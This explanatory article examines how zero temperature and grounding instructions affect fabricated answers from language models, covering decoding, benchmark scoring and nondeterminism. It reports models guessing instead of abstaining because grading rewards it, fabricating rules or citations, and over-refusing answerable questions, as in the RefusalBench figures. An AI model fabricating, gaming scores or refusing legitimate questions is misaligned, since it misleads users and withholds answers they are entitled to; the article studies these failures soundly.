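# How far zero temperature and grounding instructions reduce fabricated answers from language models

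## What counts as fabrication and how an answer is generated

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation of the text it receives. The answer is fluent and often correct, but sometimes it contains a rule, a price or a citation that does not exist, and nothing in the wording distinguishes the invented part from the rest. Most researchers call this hallucination, a word they also use for several other kinds of error. Fabrication is a narrower term for specific content, stated as fact, that neither the supplied material nor reality supports.

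People who build question-answering systems on language models commonly use two measures against fabrication, both of which take almost no effort. One is to set the sampling temperature to zero, so the system always picks the next word that the model scores highest. The other is a grounding instruction, a sentence telling the model to answer only from the documents or data it has received.

### From prompt to answer

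The text that goes into a model is its prompt. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding rule picks one token, either by drawing at random according to the probabilities or by always taking the top candidate, which is called greedy decoding. Temperature is a number that divides the scores before they become probabilities, and zero temperature is another name for greedy decoding. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. This loop continues until the model produces a stop token or the answer reaches a maximum length, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out in formulas.

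Suppose a staff assistant's answer so far reads "You are entitled to". The model might assign probabilities of 0.6 to "25", 0.25 to "28" and 0.1 to "30" (the figures are invented). No step in the loop looks up the employee's entitlement or checks a candidate against it. Once "30" is in the text, every later token continues from it, and the answer may then cite a matching section number.

The scores depend on what the model retains from training, which researchers call parametric knowledge, and on the text in the prompt. Retrieval and tool calls both add text to the prompt. Google Cloud's *Generate grounded answers with RAG* (retrieval-augmented generation) divides the process into a retrieval stage, which fetches relevant facts, and a generation stage, in which the model writes an answer from them. Microsoft's *Content risk mitigation strategies with Azure AI* recommends a pattern in which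 the application puts the retrieved text into the system message, the part of the prompt that holds the developer's standing instructions. In a tool call, the model produces a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a leave-balance lookup and an employee number. The application runs the lookup and appends the result to the text, and the model resumes generating.

The retrieved passage, the tool result and the grounding instruction all reach the model as tokens in the same prompt. They shift the next-token scores, often a great deal, but the model can still draw on what it learned in training. In the support thread *GPT Tool Output Ignored*, Salam (2026) replied to a developer whose application reportedly quoted prices from the model's training data when a function call had just returned the current ones. A single thread is weak evidence of how often this happens, but nothing in the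 mechanism rules it out.

### True of the world, or supported by the source

An answer can be judged by two independent standards, faithfulness and factuality. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness as consistency with a given source, whether or not the source is right, and factuality as agreement with the real world, whatever the source contains.

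Suppose a company raised its annual leave from 25 days to 28 in January, but the staff assistant retrieves last year's handbook page, which still lists 25. The answer "25 days" is faithful to that page but false. The assistant might instead answer "28 days", either from a public announcement in its training data or by luck. That answer is true, but it would be faithful only if someone had replaced the old page. The answer "30 days" is neither true nor faithful, and it is the only one of the three that is a fabrication.

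A reader who has only the handbook page cannot tell whether "28 days" or "30 days" is correct, since neither figure is on it. A developer therefore has good reason to treat every answer from outside the source as a failure, even if it is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If the user asks where the Olympics took place according to the document and the model answers "Paris", the paper counts this as a hallucination because the answer contradicts the input.

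Other researchers define hallucination differently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for plausible falsehoods, so "25 days" is a hallucination and "28 days" is not. Bang and colleagues ask whether an answer is consistent with the training data or the input, which makes "28 days" the hallucination instead. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that results from different benchmarks differ partly because the benchmarks define hallucination differently. A hallucination percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which of these answers the study counted.

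### Errors that are not fabrication

An answer can be wrong without containing anything invented. If a handbook page lists full-time and part-time entitlements and the model gives a full-time employee the part-time figure, it has taken the wrong figure from the page.

Sources disagree on whether outdated answers count as hallucination. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo. The answer is false, but they do not count it as hallucination because it matches what the model learned. *Best Practices for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a post on a Microsoft blog (ellienosrat, 2025), does count such answers, under the heading "temporal".

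A reasoning error is a wrong conclusion drawn from correct inputs. If the page grants 25 days plus one for every five full years of service, someone with twelve years should get 27 days, but the answer might give 28. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) also classify such errors as hallucination, with the example of a model that computes 5+5×5 as 50.

If the page has nothing on carrying unused leave into the next year and the assistant answers that staff may carry over five days until 31 March, that answer is fabricated.

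Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, scores these failures separately. Questions answerable from one document test whether a model can find and read a fact. Questions that require combining documents get a separate score, which Roig does not treat as a hallucination measure because an error there may come from a missed document or a wrong sum. Fabrication is measured with questions that the documents do not answer. The separation matters because a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another. For example, replacing last year's handbook page fixes the outdated figure but does not improve the model's arithmetic.

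### Abstention and over-refusal

The right response to the carry-over question is abstention, which means stating that the answer is unknown or is not in the source. Over-refusal is abstaining when the source does contain the answer, but papers also use the term in other ways. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses it for refusing harmless requests on safety grounds, which is a separate problem. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses it for declining to answer questions whose answers the model already has from training.

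A fabrication rate, the share of test questions that a system answers with fabricated content, is of little use to a buyer without the over-refusal rate. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but such a model is useless. Published scores are more often distorted in the opposite direction, by favoring guesses over abstentions. The usual grading gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero, so a developer who tunes a model for such tests rewards guessing.

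Bang and colleagues published figures that show the effect. They asked 13 models short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia without supplying any documents, assuming the answers were in the training data. The table below compares two of the models, both from 2024. Its third row is calculated from the published rates.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 83% | 4% |
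| Correct, of all questions | 9% | 53% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 8% | 43% |
| Wrong, of questions attempted | 48% | 45% |

Counted over all questions, the small Llama model gives about a fifth as many wrong answers as GPT-4o. Counted over the questions each model attempted, it does slightly worse. The whole of its apparent advantage comes from declining. (These wrong answers include misremembered facts as well as inventions, so neither error row is a pure fabrication rate.)

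How often a model abstains can also vary from test to test. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered answerable questions and their source passages so that some no longer had a reliable answer, and asked each model either to answer or to return a refusal code. GPT-4o, which hardly ever declined in the Wikipedia test, missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but wrongly refused over 60% of the questions that were still answerable. The two tests differ in many ways, but the explicit option to refuse probably explains much of the change. A grounding instruction with an "otherwise say you don't know" clause offers the same option, so any fall in fabrication needs to be weighed against the answerable questions the model refuses as a result.

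### How studies measure fabrication

The cleanest way to test for fabrication is to ask for information that is absent. Roig builds a database of fictional facts, uses templates to generate documents from it, and then asks about entities that appear in none of the documents or details that particular documents omit. Any specific answer about a non-existent entity must be invented, so a program can score the answers without human judgment. Bang and colleagues use a similar test without documents, asking about made-up names such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica" and a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse.

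Such probes measure the fabrication rate only on unanswerable questions. If one in ten questions from real staff has no answer in the handbook, and the assistant fabricates answers to 5% of those, this kind of fabrication affects 0.5% of its answers. The share would be much higher for a system whose documents have many gaps. These probes also miss invented details in otherwise sound answers.

Human marking can catch that detail. In RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved text, annotators marked hallucinated content word by word. This work is slow and expensive, so many studies use people only for spot checks. Muhamed and colleagues had an expert review 180 items from each of their two test sets. In one set 93.1% passed and in the other 88.3%, so both contained some faulty questions despite careful filtering.

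Researchers use another language model as judge for most large-scale scoring. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark of retrieval systems, prints the prompt for one such judge. The judge receives the question, a context without the answer, and the response, and must decide whether the response explicitly admits that it cannot answer. Bang and colleagues found that their judge was right on 96.67% of abstention decisions and 95.56% of correctness decisions.

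Automated judges also have known faults. When the models in the RefusalBench project vetted test items, they approved 91.0% of their own on average and 82.1% of one another's. Agreement between some pairs was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.061 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Roig cites earlier work in which scores from RAGAS, an automated toolkit for evaluating retrieval systems, had a correlation of only 0.55 with human ratings. Some published fabrication rates are only a few percent, about the size of a good judge's error. A difference of two points between temperature settings could therefore come from the judge's errors, unless the study scored answers by fixed rules or had people check a sample.

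### The common advice as three claims

The advice to combine the two measures comes from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI's help pages state that for data extraction and truthful question answering "the temperature of 0 is best", although the same entry warns that temperature is not the same as truthfulness. Google Cloud recommends 0.0 for its grounded-answer service. The Microsoft post pairs the constraint "only from retrieved docs" with a temperature between 0.1 and 0.4. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* advises developers to permit "I don't know" and to restrict the model to the provided documents, but gives no advice on temperature. Using both measures was not enough for one developer, who had already set the temperature to 0 and asked in the forum thread *How to prevent ChatGPT-4 from answering questions that are outside our Context* what other parameters would keep the model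 to the context.

Three separate claims sit inside this advice.

- **Repeatability:** the same prompt produces the same answer each time. Testing this requires only running the prompt again and comparing.
- **Faithfulness:** the answer stays within the supplied material. Testing this requires the material.
- **Truth:** the answer is correct about the world. Testing this requires a reference outside the system.

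Evidence that a model's answers are repeatable, faithful to a source or true is not evidence for the other two properties. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A perfectly repeatable model would have given the same wrong date each time. Faithfulness makes an answer true only if the source contains the correct answer, and according to Google Cloud's documentation, its model does not check the authenticity of the facts a user supplies. Temperature acts on the token scores after the model has computed them, so setting it to zero can make an individual choice correct only where the right token already had the highest score.

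## What zero temperature changes in the choice of words

Because temperature acts on scores that the model has already computed, a short formula describes everything it does.

### The temperature formula

Engineers call the scores logits. The probability that the software picks token i is

`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)`

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and exp is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive number. The sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025) credit the idea to Ackley's work on the Boltzmann distribution, a formula from physics in which T is physical temperature.

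Suppose three candidates have scores of 2.00, 1.49 and 1.08, and all other tokens score too low to matter. At T = 1 the formula gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Halving the temperature doubles every score, and the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. (A shortcut gives the same result: square the original probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1.)

The relative probability of two tokens depends on the gap between their scores, divided by T. The scores of the first two candidates differ by 0.51, so the second is 60% as probable as the first at T = 1, 36% at T = 0.5 and 0.6% at T = 0.1. As T approaches 0, the probability of every other token relative to the top one approaches 0. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts this setting skips the formula and picks the token with the highest score.

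Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so a wrong token that ranks first at T = 1 also ranks first at every other temperature.

Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, shorten the same ranked list. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities and draws from them. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, a top-p of 0.7 removes the third and rescales the others to 0.625 and 0.375. Neither setting has any effect at zero temperature, because both always keep the most probable token and greedy decoding always picks it.

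### A worked example

The effect of zero temperature on wrong answers depends on which answer is most probable. Suppose each answer is a single token and a test has 60 questions of type A and 40 of type B (all figures are invented). At T = 1, the right answer to a type A question has a probability of 0.50, and two wrong answers have 0.30 and 0.20. For a type B question, a wrong answer has 0.45, the right answer has 0.35 and "I do not know" has 0.20.

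| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Zero temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A questions answered wrongly | 50% | 34% | 0% |
| Type B questions answered wrongly | 45% | 55% | 100% |
| Whole test: wrong | 48% | 43% | 40% |
| Whole test: right | 44% | 53% | 60% |
| Whole test: "I do not know" | 8% | 4% | 0% |

The total improves, but the two types change in opposite directions. Zero temperature removes every wrong answer in type A, where errors came only from random sampling. In type B the model's top choice is wrong, so at zero temperature it gives that answer every time. Abstentions also disappear, because "I do not know" was never the top choice.

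With 40 questions of type A and 60 of type B, wrong answers would rise from 47% at T = 1 to 60% at zero temperature. Given these figures, the two temperatures would produce equal numbers of wrong answers if about 52% of the questions were type A. A developer cannot tell whether a real system's questions are above or below that share without testing it.

Low temperatures above zero give much the same results as zero. At T = 0.1, the bottom of the range in the Microsoft blog post, the type A error rate is 0.6% and the type B error rate is 92%. A top-p cut-off can also increase type B errors. At T = 1, a top-p of 0.7 removes "I do not know" from the list and raises the share of wrong answers from 45% to 56%.

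Kalai and colleagues found a stable error when they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is one, but with random sampling the model answered "2" or "3" every time. At zero temperature, it would very probably have given one of those two wrong answers.

In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), engineers at Trane Technologies, tested ways of making model output more dependable for industrial use. They do not treat temperature as a way of reducing hallucination. In their view, a lower setting can reduce variation between runs but cannot prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or incorrect associations in the model. That is right about type B, but it overlooks the real gain in type A.

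The gain is smaller when one token has nearly all the probability. If a retrieved passage states the figure and the right token has a probability of 0.98, zero temperature can prevent errors in at most 2% of answers. That may still be worthwhile in a system that answers thousands of questions a day.

### Questions that have no answer

Under greedy decoding, a model can abstain only if abstention is more probable than each alternative taken separately. Suppose someone asks the staff assistant who drafted the leave policy, and neither the documents nor the training data contain the name. If "I do not know" has a probability of 0.30 and invented names share the other 0.70, the assistant abstains only if each name has a probability below 0.30.

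If ten names have a probability of 0.07 each and "I do not know" has the remaining 0.30, "I do not know" is the most probable single option. The fabrication rate on such questions is 70% at T = 1, 35% at T = 0.5 and zero at zero temperature. If one name instead has 0.35 and five others have 0.07 each, the rate is 70% at T = 1, 62% at T = 0.5 and 100% at zero. A test at T = 1 would give the same result in both cases. In the second case, a test at T = 0.5 would suggest that lowering the temperature helps.

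Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured whether answering or abstaining scored higher in ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they took the score of the top token that could begin a substantive answer and subtracted the score of the top token that could begin an abstention. If this margin is positive, greedy decoding starts an answer. Their unanswerable questions included open questions with no definitive answer, questions about passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a needed document removed.

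The answer token scored higher than the abstention token on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. The higher-scoring token matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full greedy response in 97.6% of cases, so the first token nearly always indicates whether the model will abstain. The 27% is not quite a fabrication rate, because a substantive reply to a question with no definitive answer can be reasonable. The models are also small by current standards.

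In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B was given an unanswerable question, and the logit of its top answer token was 3.25 higher than that of its top abstention token. By the temperature formula, the answer token was about 26 times as probable as the abstention token at T = 1 and would be about 665 times as probable at T = 0.5.

Nguyen and colleagues also traced how the margin forms inside the models. Components in earlier layers raised the score for answering, and later components shifted the margin toward abstention, but often too weakly to reverse the earlier effect. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin at judging whether to answer. Some of the model's internal information about whether a question is answerable is therefore lost in the final scores, and temperature acts only on those scores.

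### Why the top option is often a guess

The best-known explanation, from Kalai and colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, has two parts, one about rare facts and one about how developers score models.

The argument about rare facts concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns that repeat, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday that is missing from the training text. The text still contains many sentences in which a date follows a name and the words "was born on", so a model that imitates the text well will produce a date even for a person whose birthday was missing.

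Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with sorting them into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They prove that the error rate in generation is at least about twice the error rate in sorting, minus two correction terms that are small in cases like birthdays. For a birthday that never appeared in training, sorting is no better than tossing a coin, so its error rate is near 50%, which implies an error rate near 100% in generation.

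The next step is to estimate how many facts a model has never seen. Here they build on a method of Alan Turing's, in which the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. The result is a lower bound on the error rate:

`err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ`

The symbol sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. E is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once and there are a billion examples, the bound is about 19% minus δ. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

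The bound applies to answers sampled from the model's own probabilities, which means T = 1. Greedy decoding puts all the weight on one option instead, so its error rate can be lower or higher than the bound.

The argument about scoring applies after pretraining, when developers adjust the model and choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues prove that under the usual grading, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for "I don't know", and that credit was partial.

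In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added tests of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on only 20.8%, because it declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first. When the prompt stated that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%.

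They also told four larger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) that they would lose points for errors. When each error lost as many points as three correct answers earned, all four finished with negative scores and would have done better by declining every question. The models ran at their default settings, so the experiment does not show what zero temperature would have done, but it suggests that a guess is often more probable than an abstention even when the prompt states the penalty for errors.

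In the same study, the model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Calculations from the published scores show that this check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. At zero temperature the second answer largely repeats the first, so a developer who uses the setting to reduce fabrication also loses most of this sign.

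The same theory also gives a reason to use greedy decoding. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 45% probability are right 45% of the time. For such a model, always taking the most probable answer yields at least as many right answers as drawing at random. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts from OpenAI showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains the model on rewards. The models people use have been through that later stage, so the case for greedy decoding is weaker for them.

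### Objections

The argument about rare facts is a proof, but it assumes a simplified setting in which answers are random and each has one correct wording. *Innovation (2026)* notes that its main quantities, the probability of unseen facts and the degree of miscalibration, can only be estimated indirectly. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the singleton rate does not explain invented citations well, since models often produce them even though publications usually appear many times in the training text. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

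The argument about scoring has less direct support. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking? (2026)* notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but do not separate them by experiment. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle (2026)* treats it as a hypothesis that rewards favor answering, and calls for tests that assign reward rules at random and then measure hallucination, useful answers and unnecessary abstention on the same questions. The SimpleQA results show that accuracy rankings favor guessing, but not how much of a model's guessing came from training for such rankings.

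Other explanations may also be true. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS) (2026)* lists training on human ratings as another source of hallucination, since raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. It also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model hallucinates on at least one input. In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues answer that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

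However, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward (2026)* argues, using simulated data, that removing all hallucinations through abstention also withholds a large amount of correct information, unless the model is very good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

These disputes matter more for training a better model than for setting the temperature, because every proposed cause affects the scores before temperature is applied.

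### The best next token and the best whole answer

Answers usually have many tokens, and greedy decoding chooses them one at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable answer.

Suppose an answer consists of a first name and a surname. "Anna" has a probability of 0.6 as the first name, and "David" has 0.4. The most probable surname after "Anna" has a probability of 0.4, while "Okafor" has a probability of 0.9 after "David". Greedy decoding starts with "Anna", so it produces a full name with a probability of 0.24 and misses "David Okafor", which has a probability of 0.36. The more probable full name is not necessarily the true one.

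The same effect can work against abstention. Suppose the prompt that asked for Kalai's birthday in day-month form goes to a model with no information, which gives a 10% probability to "I don't know" and spreads the other 90% evenly over the 365 dates. Each date then has a probability of about 0.25%, so "I don't know", as a whole answer, is roughly forty times as probable as any one date.

But greedy decoding starts by choosing the most probable first token. If the software splits numbers into single digits, 120 of the 365 dates begin with "1", and together they give that digit a probability of about 30%. That is higher than the probability of "I don't know", so the model goes on to produce a specific date that was no more probable than the others. If the software instead treats a two-digit day as one token, no day has a probability above about 3%, and the model abstains. The probability of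 each full answer is the same in both cases. A real model would not spread its probability so evenly, but the example shows how many improbable answers can together outweigh an abstention that is more probable than any one of them.

Once the first digit is in the text, the model is unlikely to continue with an abstention, and greedy decoding cannot go back and change the digit. Likewise, if a longer answer begins "Yes, staff may carry over", the likely next tokens are a number of days and a deadline, whether or not any such rule exists. Random sampling can also produce a misleading opening through an unlucky early token. Zero temperature prevents that, but it doesn't help when the misleading opening is the model's top choice.

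Freeman and colleagues offer a rough estimate that if an answer contains ten independent items, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. They stress that the items are not independent in practice, because one early misreading tends to spoil everything that depends on it. In their company's system, a model that handled several parts of an incident analysis in one call made an error in an early part and carried it into the later ones, producing a report that was coherent but wrong.

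*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* notes that longer reasoning creates more opportunities for correction as well as for error. In the letter-counting case, Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. The model then scored possible final answers based on text that included those letters, so the correct number could score highest.

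## Whether zero temperature gives repeatable answers, and where it can still be set

Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so the same model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time. In practice it often doesn't, because of the way computers add numbers. Developers can no longer set a temperature on several recent models.

### Why identical requests can differ

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published Horace He's detailed explanation, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4.

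Each addition can lose digits in this way, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, the result is 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to such a large number. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. The lab also took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

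A model computes its token scores from many long sums, so a different order of addition gives slightly different scores. Thinking Machines Lab argues that when a language model generates text, none of the operations that produce the scores depend on which of the parallel cores in a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first, although the cores' timing is a common explanation for the changing order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

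The lab attributes the variation to batching, in which a server processes requests from many users together. A large batch contains enough separate sums to give every core whole sums to work on. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum across several cores and then add up the partial totals. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions. To demonstrate the effect, the lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and got different results for that row.

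The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user cannot see or control. The server would produce the same output if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user repeating a single request cannot arrange that.

The differences are tiny, and they change the text only when the top two tokens are almost tied. Suppose the staff assistant's scores for "25" and "28" are 7.3124 and 7.3121. If a different batch size lowers the first score by 0.0005, greedy decoding picks "28" instead of "25".

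### How much the text varied

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at zero temperature. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight answers account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have diverged later into at least 72 versions.

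If the lab had stopped each answer after 102 tokens, it would have found no variation. Short answers are therefore probably more repeatable than long ones, though one prompt to one model can't show by how much. The lab did not check the answers for accuracy, but the first split between them did not affect it, since Queens is part of New York City. Disagreement between answers at zero temperature is weak evidence of fabrication, because it can come from two equally good wordings.

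### The fix and its cost

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This means rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out the model's operations on the GPU. Three operations involve sums whose order must be fixed: a step that rescales the numbers, matrix multiplication, and attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens.

For matrix multiplication, the lab used one method for all batch sizes, which ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Attention was harder because standard software splits a sum into a number of pieces that depends on how much other work there is. It might divide a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, for example. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead. With pieces of 256 tokens, the same sum always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

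With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the lab generated 1,000 short answers with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, took 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the standard version. The lab attributes much of the slowdown to software that had not yet been heavily optimized.

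A developer who runs an open model can make this trade directly, but a customer of a hosted service depends on the provider to make it. Even then, the guarantee covers only one combination of hardware and software, because a different GPU or a new software version can change the results.

### What a fixed seed adds

Some services also accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random numbers the software draws. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the software draws a number between 0 and 1. A draw below 0.50 selects the first token, a draw between 0.50 and 0.80 the second, and a higher draw the third. If the seed produces a draw of 0.62, every repeat of the request selects the second token, as long as the probabilities stay the same.

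A seed does not remove the effect of batching. If the seeded draw is 0.4999 and rounding lowers the first token's probability from 0.5000 to 0.4998, the software selects the second token instead of the first. At zero temperature, a seed has no effect because greedy decoding uses no random numbers. A code sample in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* nevertheless sets the temperature to 0 and the seed to 5, along with top-p and top-k values that also have no effect.

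A fixed seed also doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. At T = 1 with a fixed seed, the system in the earlier worked example would still get about half of a large set of type A questions wrong, and give the same wrong answers on every run.

### Repeating the same fabrication

Suppose the staff assistant runs on a perfectly repeatable server, and its top choice for the carry-over question is the invented "five days until 31 March". Everyone who types the same question receives the same invented rule. Two colleagues who compare answers may take the match as confirmation. If the assistant had given them different deadlines, they would have had a reason to check.

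Repeatability also applies only to identical prompts. If an employee asks "How much leave can I carry over?" instead of "Can I carry over leave?", the model's scores change and its answer may change too.

Repeatable output is still useful for testing. A developer who finds a fabricated answer can reproduce it, change the prompt or the document, and know that any difference in the new answer comes from that change.

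### Why hidden reasoning complicates the setting

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in text hidden from the user. The model generates both the reasoning and the answer one token at a time, so a sampling temperature affects both. The reasoning can also be very long. Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* lists a default limit of 65,536 tokens for reasoning and answer together. The answers about Feynman first diverged at token 103, and a long chain of reasoning has many more points where a near-tie could change the text.

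Using greedy decoding, which always picks the top token, for the final answer alone would not solve this. The employee with twelve years of service is entitled to 25 days plus one for every five full years. The reasoning might correctly count two full periods in most runs and arrive at 27 days, but round 2.4 up to three in others and arrive at 28. Once either total is in the text, the model will almost certainly repeat it in the answer. If one run in five rounds up, about one answer in five will be wrong.

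Greedy decoding throughout the reasoning creates a different problem. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it strongly recommended leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warned that lower values could cause looping or worse results, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks, because Google had optimized the model's reasoning for the default setting, but it gave no figures. Looping is a plausible risk of greedy decoding because, if the most probable continuation of a passage is the same passage again, there is no random draw to break the cycle. Experiments have measured this effect.

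### Which models still accept a temperature

Google has since moved from discouraging low temperatures to ignoring the setting. In January 2026, Google Cloud gave the same advice to keep Gemini 3 at a temperature of 1.0. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* strongly recommended that developers leave temperature, top-p and top-k at their defaults for that model, which was released in May.

On 21 July 2026 Google (2026) deprecated all three settings, meaning that developers should stop using them. According to the entry for that day in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values. So do Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September (Google Cloud, *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*), and Gemini 4 Argon, which became generally available in October. By 2 December 2026, Google Cloud was telling developers to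 remove the settings when moving to any of its four main Gemini 4 models, including Neon, released on 18 November.

A developer may not notice the change, because a request with a temperature of 0 still returns an answer even though the setting does nothing. Schmalbach, a software developer who blogged about the change, points out that a successful request therefore does not show that an application still behaves as intended. He also reports that Google's July guide said later generations would reject such requests with an error, which would have alerted developers. However, Google's guide to Gemini 4 Argon says the model ignores the settings.

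Some applications can lose the zero-temperature setting without any change to their code. Google announced on 2 November 2026 that from 1 December it would redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Releasebot, *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). Both replacements ignore temperature, so an application that had used greedy decoding would begin to receive sampled answers.

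To make output more deterministic, Google Cloud recommends a system instruction with explicit rules. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google Cloud suggests adjusting the thinking level, which controls how much the model reasons, or supplying a schema, a fixed format for the answer. None of these replaces greedy decoding:

- An instruction can make one answer more probable, but the software may still draw another.
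- A schema can require a whole number of days, but an invented "30" fits it as well as a correct "25".
- A lower thinking level leaves less reasoning in which runs can diverge, but Google warns that quality can drop on hard tasks.

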